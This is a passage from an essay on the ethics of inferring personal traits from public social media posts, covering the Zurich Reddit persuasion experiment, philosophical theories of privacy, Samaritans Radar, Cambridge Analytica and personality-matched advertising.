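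Participants were uncomfortable with an inference they thought was wrong in 22 cases and with one they thought was right in 15. The accurate inferences included one about gender identity and legal records and another about unpublished research. Participants also objected when the tool drew a lasting conclusion from something they had written for a temporary purpose. For example, one participant had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the tool recorded an interest in acting.

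Comfort varied widely by recipient, averaging 3.75 for the AI company using an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the company and got something in return, which was not true of the others. The survey tied each recipient to one purpose, so the averages don't separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the use.

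These were private chats, not public posts, and the 18 participants, who know AI well, are a small and unusual sample. People who post in public may expect more strangers to read their words. But a researcher who profiles mossyledger's account is more like the advertiser than the AI company, since mossyledger has no dealings with the researcher and gets nothing in return. The participants also saw the inferences about them, and some wanted a way to correct the wrong ones, while mossyledger doesn't know that anyone has made inferences about her.

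### The Zurich experiment

The subreddit r/changemyview has about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to change their mind, and publicly award a "delta" to a reply that succeeds. This makes it an attractive place to study persuasion.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to secretly post LLM-written replies on Reddit. The researchers reviewed the replies before posting them, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. Some were written in the voices of invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran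 a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The team also profiled some of the people it was trying to persuade. One LLM guessed a poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their Reddit history, and the LLM that wrote the reply used those guesses to adapt its argument to the person. Someone who asked strangers to challenge a view about policing might have received an answer designed for a conservative woman of about 40 in Texas, without knowing that an LLM had guessed these traits and written the answer.

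The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024. The university says the committee called this study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team followed neither part. It told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. In an email quoted by eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it.

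The moderators disagreed and complained to the university, asking it to prevent publication and apologise. On 26 April 2025 they told their members what had happened. They pointed out that OpenAI had used posts from the same subreddit to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the subreddit's members. OpenAI's method avoids the deception, but it also uses people's posts without asking each of them.

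On 28 April, Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval but had given the principal investigator a warning. Within days, the university changed its position, telling 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by the academics Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, also called the experiment unethical, while defending research on platforms in general.

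The researchers had one good argument for not asking each poster beforehand. People who know they are debating a program probably react differently, so asking would have spoiled the test. Malicious groups can run the same operation without telling anybody, and the public benefits from knowing how well it works. But this doesn't explain why the team didn't ask the moderators, who could have refused or set conditions without any poster learning which replies were fake.

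Under the American rules, the replies would have made the posters human subjects, because the team interacted with them. The exemption for harmless interventions would not have applied, since it excludes deception unless people agree in advance to be misled. If the team had only inferred the posters' age, ethnicity and politics from their public history and never replied, it could probably have used the exemption for publicly available information. Most of the criticism concerned the bots and their invented identities, but anyone who objects to inference itself would consider the profiling a separate wrong.

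### The case against requiring consent

Researchers who collect public posts usually give four reasons for not asking for consent: there are too many people to ask, those who agree are unrepresentative, the risk is low and the research is valuable.

Asking for consent is harder in larger datasets. Messaging the 10,288 Reddit users in PANDORA would be feasible, though Reddit might treat the messages as spam, and many of the accounts are probably abandoned. Contacting everyone who wrote a hundred million tweets would not be feasible. But studies that need that many tweets rarely need a personality score for each user, so scale is the weakest reason not to ask for consent in the datasets that reveal most about individuals.

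Requiring consent can also distort a sample. Suppose half of a site's users worry about privacy, and 20% of them agree to take part, compared with 70% of everyone else. Worried users would then make up 22% of the volunteers instead of 50%. If people who worry about privacy tend to be more neurotic, the study would underestimate how common neuroticism is. Rare groups could almost disappear from the sample. The MBTI9k researchers found only 16 people with an ESFJ flair. About a third of myPersonality users donated their data, and at that rate only about five of the 16 would have remained.

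Researchers can't always correct for this, because they know little about the people who refused. But existing samples are already badly skewed towards people who like talking about personality tests, and their makers use them anyway.

The argument that this research is low-risk is strong for averages but weak for files with a row for each person. Few people would mind contributing one tweet to a study of millions, and the survey supports this. The risk from a row is harder to estimate because it depends on who obtains the file later and what tools they have. Researchers also usually judge the risk of their own projects, and they benefit from finding it small.

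Scientists have used public posts to track disease and to understand how people respond to disasters, and the PANDORA team used its data to show that a gender classifier made more mistakes about women. Requiring individual consent for all such work would prevent some of it. A study's value is a reason to do it, but doesn't show that asking permission was impossible. The Zurich team's question was valuable, but the team could still have asked the moderators for permission.

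### Notice, community permission and debriefing

Researchers could notify users and let them opt out, one of several alternatives that take less work than getting individual consent. In the Twitter survey, 80% of respondents said they would want to know if a researcher had used their tweet, and 29% said they would opt out of all academic research if they could. At that rate, about 3,000 of PANDORA's 10,288 users would opt out, and the remaining 7,300 or so would still make a large dataset. But an opt-out counts silence as agreement, so it would include someone who stopped using Reddit in 2018 and never saw the message, though she might be the person who most wanted to leave her old comments behind.

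Researchers could ask a community's moderators for permission, since moderators know its norms and can consult members. This would have suited the Zurich experiment, which took place in one subreddit. It works less well for trait inference, because a user's posting history spans many communities. The moderators of a running subreddit could agree to a study of how runners talk about injuries, but they have no authority over what mossyledger posted in another subreddit about a bad winter. Moderators are also volunteers whom the members did not necessarily choose, so their permission can supplement a member's consent but can't replace it.

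Debriefing, or telling people about a study afterwards, lets researchers observe natural behaviour and still gives people a chance to object. In the Twitter survey, it reduced discomfort only from 67% to 50%. If researchers haven't shared their data, they can delete a person's record on request. They can't recall copies that others have already downloaded, or reverse the effect of an argument that has changed someone's mind.

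When a study needs a trait label for each person, the best option is data donation, in which people hand over posts they have already written, as myPersonality's users did. For studies that publish only averages, a public notice and a simple way to opt out would probably meet most users' expectations without much work for researchers.

### Why one person's consent cannot protect another

Even if everyone in a dataset consented, other people would still be exposed. Suppose 10,000 of a site's million users volunteer their posts and take a personality test, and a researcher trains a model on the results. Anyone who has the model can then score the other 990,000 users from their posts, though those users never took the test.

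If mossyledger refuses to volunteer, the researcher trains on 9,999 people instead of 10,000. The model barely changes, and it would be about as accurate on her as if she had said yes. Consent lets her decide whether the training data includes her, but gives her almost no control over what others can infer about her. This differs from the problem Facebook users faced when their friends' consent gave an app access to their data, because the volunteers here share none of her data.

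When other people disclose a trait, a person's silence about it can also be informative. Suppose nearly everyone over 30 in a running subreddit shows their age in their flair, the label beside their username, because results for older runners are grouped by age, while younger runners rarely do. A blank flair then suggests that a user is under 30, even though she has disclosed nothing herself.

General knowledge often has this effect, and it isn't always objectionable. A medical study that links smoking to cancer lets an insurer charge every smoker more, including those who declined to take part. Hardly anyone thinks the researchers needed permission from all smokers, because that rule would let any one smoker block research about all of them. Requiring unanimous consent to study the way anxious people write would be just as unreasonable.

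A smoker can at least see which fact an insurer is using, and can dispute it or stop smoking. A person scored from her word choices usually doesn't know the score exists. So it makes more sense to ask for her consent before applying a model to her than to ask for everyone's consent before training it. An employer who wants to score applicants' posts could ask each of them, although an applicant who needs the job is hardly free to refuse.

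LLMs weaken the link between volunteers and predictions even further. A zero-shot model needs no labelled volunteers, so there is no study that anyone could decline to join. None of the research rules described here apply to a stranger who pastes slowkettle's comments into a chatbot to find out her age, and the stranger has no reason to ask for her consent.

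## Does it matter that the posts were already public?

The stranger who pastes slowkettle's comments into a chatbot breaks no research rule, but may still wrong her. The usual defence is that she posted her comments where anyone could read them. Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, used this defence when it launched its Radar app in 2014. The app scanned the public tweets of everyone its user followed and sent an alert if one of them seemed to be in distress. Samaritans did not tell the people who wrote the tweets or ask for their consent.

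Samaritans wrote in its answers to common questions about Radar that "user privacy is not an issue", because all the tweets were public. Within days, critics had started a petition accusing the charity of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health. Samaritans suspended Radar, and took it offline for good nine days after the launch. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) uses the case to ask whether people keep any right to privacy over what they have made public, or over what others can infer from it.

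### The permissive argument

Samaritans gave its defence in a few sentences, but a careful version has four premises:

1. The user published the posts freely.
2. Anyone may read what a user has freely published, and pass it on.
3. Anyone may draw any conclusion from what they may read.
4. If no step in a process infringes a right, the whole process infringes none.

It follows that someone who infers a trait from a user's public posts infringes no right of hers.

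Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the claims about drawing conclusions and adding up steps. Under Mainz's Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Jones often boasts about his pickup truck to his neighbour Tim, a data scientist. Tim trains a model on public databases and discovers that people who own that kind of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones wanted to keep his politics private and didn't know that the truck revealed them. Mainz thinks Tim has violated no right, because Jones chose to talk about the truck, Tim obtained the databases legitimately, and Tim inferred Jones's politics from that information.

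Mainz compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of property, which holds that a distribution of wealth, however unequal, is just if it began justly and changed only through just steps. Mainz accepts that the comparison doesn't excuse someone who tricked Jones into mentioning the truck, and that it leaves open whether Tim may use what he has learned, for example to manipulate Jones's vote.

In her 1975 paper *The Right to Privacy*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that there is a distinct right to privacy. If somebody uses an X-ray device to look at a picture you keep in a wall safe, she thought, they violate your right as its owner to decide who looks at it. If someone tortures you to get a secret, they violate your right not to be hurt. Thomson thought she could explain every supposed privacy right this way, and that "the right to privacy" is only a name for a cluster of other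 rights.

Thomson also held that "none of us has a right over any fact" to stop others from knowing it, though looking or listening to learn it can violate a right. In her view, a passer-by who stops to listen to a couple shouting at each other beside an open window may be behaving badly but violates no right. She did not discuss inference, but Rumbold and Wilson think her reasoning covers it, and Mainz relies on the same idea.

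According to the lecture notes *Thomson on privacy*, Thomson thought that people have a right not to be caused distress, which could count against publishing private facts about them, but that the public interest in a free press outweighs it. This argument helps a newspaper more than it helps someone who shares a spreadsheet of personality scores. The spreadsheet may also have public value, but its makers would have to show that this value outweighs the distress.

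Most theorists disagree with Thomson. *The right to privacy unveiled* reports that the vast majority believe in a moral right to privacy, though they disagree about what it is. According to *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* (2009), the journal that published her paper ran two replies in the same issue. In one, Thomas Scanlon held that the various privacy rights share a source in people's interest in being free from certain intrusions. In the other, James Rachels argued that people need to control what others know about them to have different kinds of relationship. Mossyledger's doctor is entitled to hear about her bad winter and her bank is entitled to know her income, but neither is entitled to know both.

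Inference is a good test of this disagreement. Someone who infers slowkettle's age doesn't open her safe, enter her house or touch her, so none of the rights in Thomson's cluster applies. Anyone who thinks the inference wrongs her has to appeal to a right about information itself.

### From a running forum to a dataset

Some critics reject the premise that anyone may pass on a published post. The best known is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. To apply it, one asks whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. Mossyledger shows the flair "F27" in a running subreddit, and researchers copy it into a dataset:

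| | In the running subreddit | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mossyledger | Mossyledger |
| Sender | Mossyledger | The researchers |
| Recipients | Runners, and anyone who visits | Anyone who obtains the file |
| Information | Age and gender | Age and gender, beside a neuroticism score, a neighbourhood and years of comments |
| Terms | She shows it so that runners can compare times | Others copy it without asking, for whatever they want to study |

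Only the person the information is about stays the same. Nissenbaum treats a change like this as a reason to think the copying violates privacy, but not as proof. She then asks whether the new flow serves important values, including those of the original setting, better than the old one did. In favour of the dataset, researchers used PANDORA to show that a gender classifier made more mistakes about women. Against it, runners who heard about the dataset might stop showing their ages, which would spoil the comparisons the flairs are for. Michael Zimmer has used Nissenbaum's theory to criticise actual releases of social media data.

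One objection is that the norms of a public website are unclear. Mossyledger's agreement with Reddit told her that other services could fetch her comments, so someone could argue that copying has always been normal there. The survey of Twitter users suggests otherwise, since most did not know that researchers used tweets. But if norms are just what people expect, then scraping will stop violating privacy once enough people have heard of it. Nissenbaum can avoid this result because she also judges norms by the values they serve, but then her conclusions depend largely on those values, and people disagree about them.

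American courts have sometimes taken the opposite approach. In 1947, *Harper's Bazaar* printed a photograph of a married couple embracing at an ice cream stand in a market, and the couple sued. The Supreme Court of California held that the photograph by itself did not invade their privacy, since it only let more people see what they had chosen to do in public. For Nissenbaum, showing the embrace to a magazine's readers instead of a few shoppers is the kind of change that needs a justification.

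The example of faces makes her position more persuasive. A face is among the most public kinds of personal information, because nearly everyone shows theirs in the street. *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?* discusses PimEyes and Clearview AI, two companies that took images of faces from the internet for their own purposes. Few people would say that going out in public gives a company permission to identify them by their face for the rest of their lives.

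### When harmless steps add up

The legal scholar Daniel Solove disputes a different part of the argument, the assumption that harmless steps can't add up to a wrong. He calls combining scattered facts about a person "aggregation." It can reveal what no single fact did, and it upsets people's reasonable expectations, because someone who gives out a little information in each of several places doesn't expect anyone to hold all of it.

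Mossyledger's flairs, each harmless in its own subreddit, are an example. Acts that are innocent one by one can be wrong together. Two hundred phone calls in a day are harassment, even if each call would be fine on its own. So it isn't enough for a permissive philosopher to reply that a person who reads one subreddit and then another has done two innocent things.

Secretly following a woman through public places every day for a year and writing down where she goes is a closer comparison than phone harassment, because slowkettle notices nothing. The man who follows her only looks at her, as any passerby may, but most people would still think he wrongs her, even if she never finds out.

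Time can have a similar effect. In *Privacy, Publicity, and the Right to Be Forgotten*, Carnegy-Arbuthnott (2023) asks what claims people have against others digging up facts that have long been on the public record. A comment from 2015 was always available, but until recently somebody had to go looking for it.

### What someone did not mean to share

Rumbold and Wilson accept that people give up privacy over what they choose to publish, but deny that this extends to every conclusion a reader could draw. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who gives her DNA to science and posts it online under her name to encourage other donors. She keeps her rare genetic disorder secret and doesn't realise that an expert could detect it in the data. Brian, a researcher, discovers the disorder and tells the newspapers.

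According to the permissive argument, Brian violates no right of Annabel's. Rumbold and Wilson disagree because they think people can waive a right only on purpose. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in her car still owns the car. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not to reveal her disorder, so she keeps her right to privacy over the disorder.

People sometimes make it impossible for others to respect their privacy. If your neighbours have a furious argument with the windows open, you can't avoid knowing that they are arguing. Rumbold and Wilson think this cancels only the duties you can't fulfil. You can still try not to follow the details, and you can still keep quiet about them.

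They accept the surprising result that working out someone's secret can infringe her right to privacy, even if the person who works it out tells no one. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deliberately deduced her disorder from her stories, he would infringe that right. They soften this in three ways. Some conclusions are impossible to avoid drawing. Infringing a right can be justified, as when a detective investigates a murder or a woman tells her family that her sister has lost her job so that they can help. And people only have to hold back from such inferences when they have reason to think the person would want the information kept private.

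Under this last condition, Rumbold and Wilson would allow a study that detects flu from tweets, because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their symptoms don't seem to mind others knowing. They reject Radar, because most people treat suicidal thoughts as private. The condition works less well for minorities, whose norms other people may not know. An Orthodox Jewish woman might consider a photograph of her uncovered hair very private, and her neighbour in an English village might not know this. Rumbold and Wilson answer that people should consider whether somebody might belong to a group with different norms. This would be difficult for someone profiling thousands of strangers, who will include members of many such groups.

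They also say that the right to privacy doesn't cover judgements of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest, because those are for other people to make. So slowkettle probably can't object if a reader judges her conscientious. Neuroticism is a harder case, because estimating it is close to guessing about someone's health.

### The replies to Rumbold and Wilson

Mainz has two main replies. One is that people can waive a right by accident. On some theories, consent is an act of communication, so it depends on what a person's behaviour conveys to others, whatever she privately intended. Accidental waivers are plausible, but Mainz needs the much stronger claim that publishing a post waives the right to everything that can be inferred from it. When slowkettle writes about a holiday house, she conveys that strangers may read the comment and answer it. It is hard to see how she also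 conveys that they may work out her medical history.

Mainz adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share. That is a good reason to expect people to be more careful, but people who expect these inferences haven't thereby permitted them, just as someone who walks home through a dangerous street hasn't agreed to be robbed.

The other reply is that Rumbold and Wilson ask too much. Suppose Tim knows which trucks Republicans drive, and knows he couldn't help inferring Jones's politics from his truck. He would seem to have a duty to look away when Jones drives up, or to cover his ears when Jones mentions the truck. A person who is bad at logic might even have a duty not to take a logic course. Mainz also objects that the view makes it possible to violate someone's rights just by having a thought, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

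These objections are strong against a right that covers inferences people make in their heads, but much weaker against one that restricts software. Running a classifier on a million accounts is something a person chooses to do, not a thought they can't help having. Mainz argues that Tim is even more clearly innocent when a model does the reasoning, since no inference takes place in his mind. But Tim decided whom to look up, which trait to predict and whether to read the result.

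Mainz's argument also only covers conclusions that follow with certainty. Mainz argues that information is "closed under entailment", so anyone who has the premises already has the conclusion. But Jones's truck only makes his vote likely, and Tim learned how likely from the data of thousands of strangers.

### Is a good guess like looking in the safe?

In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) argues that these statistical guesses can violate privacy in the same way as Thomson's X-ray device. Suppose one person X-rays your safe and finds a letter from a cancer clinic, while another predicts from your shopping and posts, about as reliably, that you have cancer. If the X-ray wrongs you because it takes away your control over how you present yourself, the prediction seems to wrong you for the same reason. The philosopher Andrei Marmor bases the right to privacy on people's interest in choosing, within reason,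 which sides of themselves to show to whom. Munch finds that other leading explanations of why privacy violations are wrong also apply to predictions.

Munch thinks that people can have an interest in what others consider likely about them, as well as in what others know, and calls this interest "credal privacy". An employer who thinks an applicant is 60% likely to be ill may reject her without claiming to know that she is. Munch accepts that a probability is not knowledge. Someone who knows that most pit bulls are dangerous doesn't know that a particular pit bull is.

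Munch goes further and suggests that the right to privacy may sometimes require people to suspend judgement about each other's private affairs. This contradicts Thomson, and Munch says the suggestion depends on controversial assumptions, including that people have some direct control over their beliefs. The X-ray comparison doesn't need those assumptions, so it is easier to defend.

However, the comparison is weaker when the prediction is less accurate. A stranger learns much less from a personality score that correlates with a questionnaire at 0.3 or 0.4 than from an open safe. Age and sex are easier to infer, but most people reveal them to anyone who meets them. Munch's argument therefore applies best to predictions that are both sensitive and fairly accurate, as some predictions of sexual orientation may be.

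### Rights against prediction by machine

A right could also restrict only what machines do. Thomas Ploug proposes a right not to be profiled by AI from publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Ploug argues that personal data need protection because others can use them to control or stigmatise people, and that AI profiling exposes people to these dangers more than other ways of processing data do. Friends could still guess at each other's traits, but Ploug rejects the premise that anyone may draw any conclusion by any means.

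Sune Holm objected that some people would have reason to prefer that attempts to control them rest on accurate predictions, and that a right not to be profiled by AI could burden people by letting others press them to consent. In *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, Ploug replies that neither objection is a reason to reject the right. The second is more serious, since an applicant who needs a job will probably agree to be profiled. But without the right, the employer could profile her without asking, and she might never find out.

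Rainer Mühlhoff argues that predicting personal information about someone from many other people's data, without her knowledge and against her will, violates her "predictive privacy." The permissive argument considers only slowkettle's posts and what a reader does with them. Mühlhoff objects that the reader also needs the writing of millions of other people, and that companies that hold such data gain power over everyone.

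Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, calls for a collective, political response rather than another individual right. *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy* makes a similar case and quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compared data privacy to air quality, which individual choices can't protect. Mühlhoff openly writes for sympathetic readers and does not try to persuade sceptics. A sceptic can fairly ask why a company's power should make an inference wrong, when the remedy might be to limit how the company may use the inference. Kohl and Eisler (2021) defend profiling of individuals and groups against some criticisms of stereotyping.

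The collective approach also raises the question of whether volunteers do something wrong by sharing data about themselves. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz discuss the claim that the right to privacy should expand to cover cases in which one person's disclosures let others learn about somebody else. Mainz's own paper describes a hypothetical case in which Facebook works out the politics of someone without an account from what her friends have shared. Mainz thinks this violates nobody's privacy, because people draw such conclusions about their friends' friends all the time. A right that forbade this would be demanding, since nearly everything people say about themselves is evidence about their relatives.

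### Four guesses about a pregnancy

Slowkettle claimed the bedroom furthest from the kitchen in her New Year holiday house. Suppose the reason is that she is pregnant, has told nobody, and can't bear the smell of cooking. A friend who is sharing the house might guess this. A company's software might guess it while scanning a million accounts. The software might also be wrong about her, or be right and store the result where nobody ever reads it. None of the philosophers discusses this example, but their views suggest roughly these answers:

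| View | A friend guesses | Software guesses for a million people | The software is wrong | The software is right, but nobody reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference Principle (Mainz) | No violation | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Contextual integrity (Nissenbaum) | Normal between friends | Probably breaks the norms | Probably breaks the norms | Depends on how the company got the posts |
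| Only deliberate waivers count (Rumbold and Wilson) | Infringes her right only if the friend pries | Infringes her right | Unclear | May still infringe her right |
| Predictions can be like X-rays (Munch) | Possible if the friend pries | Can violate her right | Can violate her right | Can violate her right |
| Right against AI profiling (Ploug) | Outside the right | Violation without consent | Violation without consent | Violation without consent |
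| Predictive privacy (Mühlhoff) | Outside the concept | Violation | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |

The friend's guess is the easiest case, because people guess at one another's feelings and troubles all the time, and a friend who never did would be a poor friend. If the guess just occurs to her, even Rumbold and Wilson see nothing wrong with it, though they would expect her to keep it to herself. If she searches slowkettle's whole Reddit history for confirmation, she is prying, and the comments being public does little to excuse it.

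The wrong guess is harder. Suppose that 4% of women of slowkettle's age are pregnant, and that a remark like hers is ten times as common among pregnant women as among others. Out of 100 such women, the 4 who are pregnant get a combined weight of 40 and the others a weight of 96, so her chance of being pregnant is 40/136, or about 29%. If the friend also knows that slowkettle has stopped drinking wine, and this is five times as common among pregnant women, the chance rises to 200/296, or about 68%.

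If slowkettle isn't pregnant, nobody has learned a secret about her, and Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief could violate her privacy. But an employer who sees "29%" may still choose another applicant, and will probably never discover the mistake. She can also object to the attempt to find out, just as a diary's owner can object to someone who breaks into it and finds only shopping lists.

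Philosophers disagree about how to explain this complaint. Munch proposes that the right to privacy protects people from certain inquiries into their lives, whatever the inquirer finds. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects this account and argues for a simpler solution that also applies to other rights. On either approach, a company can't excuse itself by showing that its guess about slowkettle was false.

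If nobody reads what was inferred about slowkettle, whether her privacy is violated depends on whether privacy is about what other people think of her. *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* argues that it is, because people care about privacy when they care how others see them. Information that sits unread on a server can't change anyone's opinion of her, so storing it puts her privacy at risk but doesn't violate it. This seems right as long as the file stays unread, but she can't check that, and the company may later sell the file, lose it or decide to read it.

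### Wronging without harm

A sceptic might say that harm explains all these judgements. The friend's guess is harmless, the company's guess could lose slowkettle a job, and the unread file is worrying only because somebody might read it. If so, nobody needs a special right against inference, and the sensible policy is to find out which uses of inference hurt people and stop those.

The usual counterexample is a person who wrongs someone without harming her. Imagine a man who reads his flatmate's diary, puts it back, tells nobody and treats her exactly as before. Most people think she has a complaint. Thomson can explain this without a right to privacy, because the diary belongs to the flatmate. But suppose the man learns the same things by running her public posts through a chatbot. He hasn't touched anything she owns, so anyone who still thinks he wrongs her needs another explanation.

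Munch argues that trying to uncover a secret can be wrong because it creates a risk of later abuse, even if the abuse never happens. Buying rat poison harms nobody, but a man who buys it to kill his wife has already done something wrong. This explains why the man with the chatbot is dangerous if he is vindictive or careless, but not what he does wrong if he is certain to keep quiet.

Marmor's account would explain it, because the flatmate loses some control over how she appears to the man she lives with, whether or not she finds out. The sceptic can answer that she feels no loss. Part of the dispute is about whether the word "harm" covers that loss of control. The substantive question is whether something can be bad for a person if it never affects her experience or her prospects. People who think secret infidelity is bad for the deceived partner already believe it can.

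The sceptic can also cite some philosophers' observation that people who believe in an all-knowing and wholly good God don't usually accuse that God of violating their privacy. If knowledge alone violated privacy, God would violate it more than anyone. The example suggests that people mind who knows, how they found out and what they might do. All of these worries still apply when a company infers people's traits.

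### Whether scale, intent or method marks the line

Mainz argues that scale makes no principled difference. If one person may guess a stranger's politics, then Facebook may guess a million people's. That is a fair point about each guess taken separately. But suppose each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching somebody who uses it to hurt the person it describes. Someone who guesses once can reasonably ignore that risk. A company that guesses a million times should expect to hurt about 100 people, and can't dismiss that harm as bad luck. Scale also lets the company sort a whole population before anyone in it has done anything.

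Good intentions don't by themselves make these inferences acceptable. Samaritans wanted to prevent suicides, but anyone could sign up to Radar, so a bully could have received the same alerts as a friend. Intent matters more to whether a person is treated with respect. Someone who sets out to discover what a person is hiding shows her less respect than someone who happens to notice it, and using a program to search for undisclosed pregnancies is always deliberate.

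Method is the weakest of the three. If an investigator spends 30 hours reading slowkettle's comments and reaches the same conclusion that an LLM reaches in a minute, slowkettle has the same complaint against both. Ploug's distinction between AI and other methods is still useful, because a rule needs a boundary that people can recognise, and AI makes profiling at scale practical. But the distinction is a proxy for scale, and a rule based on it would not cover a determined stalker who profiles someone by hand.

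A general ban on inference would be much worse than drawing any of these lines. Biographers infer that dead poets were depressed, journalists that ministers are lying, and forum members that a new user is a scammer. Stopping them would require controlling what people think and say. The critics have a stronger case when they propose restricting actions, such as running software to find a hidden trait in people one has no dealings with, recording the result beside a username, or passing it on. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a legal right to "reasonable inferences", which would also regulate conclusions without banning them.

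### Research that reports only averages

Researchers often say they have no interest in any individual and publish only results about groups. Thomson and Mainz would have no objection if the researchers obtained the posts legitimately. Rumbold and Wilson raise the question but leave it open. Their principle could still count against such a study, because the researchers may have to predict each person's trait before calculating an average. If a program makes the predictions and deletes them without anyone reading them, the researchers have probably learned nothing about slowkettle that she wanted to hide.

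Nissenbaum would care that readers of the study receive only an average, which is a very different flow of information from a file of individual scores. She could still ask whether copying the posts fitted the norms of the community they came from. Ploug's right would be stricter if it applied to every profile an AI system makes, because the researchers would need each person's consent even for scores they deleted within seconds. That requirement seems excessive for a study of flu but more reasonable for a study of depression in a small support group.

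Group results can also reveal something about individuals. Suppose a study reports that 30% of the regulars in a forum of 400 people show signs of depression, compared with 8% of Reddit users overall. Anyone who knows that mossyledger is a regular there now has reason to think the chance that she is depressed is about 30% instead of 8%. Munch's idea of credal privacy gives her grounds to object, even though the study never mentions her. The researchers could reduce the problem by combining results from many forums or by not naming the forums.

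Mühlhoff is concerned about the model the study produces along with its findings. A stranger can learn almost nothing about slowkettle from Glasgow's average extraversion score, but if the researchers share the model used to calculate it, the stranger can use that model to estimate her extraversion.

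## How the profiles are used and what harm has been shown

An estimate of slowkettle's extraversion has no effect until someone uses it. Advertisers and political campaigns want such estimates to change what people buy or how they vote. Governments want to find people they distrust, and a former partner may want to frighten or embarrass someone. Researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments, but for most other uses the evidence is individual cases, partly because people who lose a job or a visa over a profile may never learn that it existed.

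### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica heard in late 2013 or early 2014 that Facebook Likes could predict personality, and it hoped to sell American campaigns advertising based on such predictions. Two regulators later documented what it did. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out facts that the Commission accepted as undisputed because the bankrupt company never answered the complaint. The ICO (2020) wrote its final account for Parliament after reviewing 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents.

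Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, already had a Facebook app. Facebook then let apps collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. In April 2014 it announced an end to this, but it gave existing apps another year, which made Kogan an attractive partner. He founded a company, Global Science Research, and in June it signed a contract with SCL Elections, which was acting for Cambridge Analytica. The project then had four steps:

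1. A survey firm recruited Americans, who received a few dollars each for answering questions and letting the app read their Facebook data.
2. Kogan used their answers and Likes to train a model that predicted the Big Five traits from Likes alone.
3. He applied the model to their friends, who had answered nothing. He generally wanted at least 10 Likes before he trusted a score.
4. Kogan and the company matched people to American voter records by name, birth date and location. The resulting rows could hold a voter's name, address, likely party and predicted personality.

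At first, half the people recruited refused to share their Facebook data. The project then added a promise not to download "your name or any other identifiable information", but it still collected their Facebook user IDs, which anyone can use to find their profiles.

Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, which collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 for each user. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid just over $500,000 for the data, or about a cent per friend.

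The company advertised 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Its analysts mostly used freely available software. Their models had some success with the people whose data was used to train them, but the ICO expected them to be much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's staff were also sceptical.

The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but it couldn't determine whether any specific part of a campaign had relied on it. Its investigation was looking for breaches of data law and couldn't have shown how many votes the adverts changed, because that would have required comparing voters who saw them with similar voters who hadn't.

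The ICO found no involvement by the company in the 2016 Brexit referendum beyond some initial enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union. Kogan had supplied data on American voters, which would have been no use in the referendum. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that pro-Brexit figures were presenting the finding as a general acquittal, although the ICO's letter was limited in scope. The complaint is fair, since the wider investigation also led to fines for two Leave campaigns, Vote Leave and Leave.EU.

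The evidence of deception and carelessness is much firmer than the evidence of influence. The app misled its users, and their friends had no say. Copies of the data ended up in personal Gmail accounts and with staff at two universities, with little thought for security. The model's mediocre performance does not reduce these harms.

### Adverts matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested personality-matched adverts on more than 3.5 million people in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the team used Likes as a stand-in for it. In the myPersonality data, people who Liked the science-fiction series "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who Liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. Advertisers can show an advert to everyone who Liked a page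 without scoring anybody individually.

In the largest experiment, a British beauty retailer showed women adverts written for extraverts or for introverts. Of about 1.58 million women who saw the advert that matched their group, 238 bought something, compared with 152 of about 1.55 million who saw the other advert. Matching raised purchases from about 10 to about 15 per 100,000 women, a 50% increase, or one extra sale for every 19,000 women reached. It made no difference to how many women clicked.

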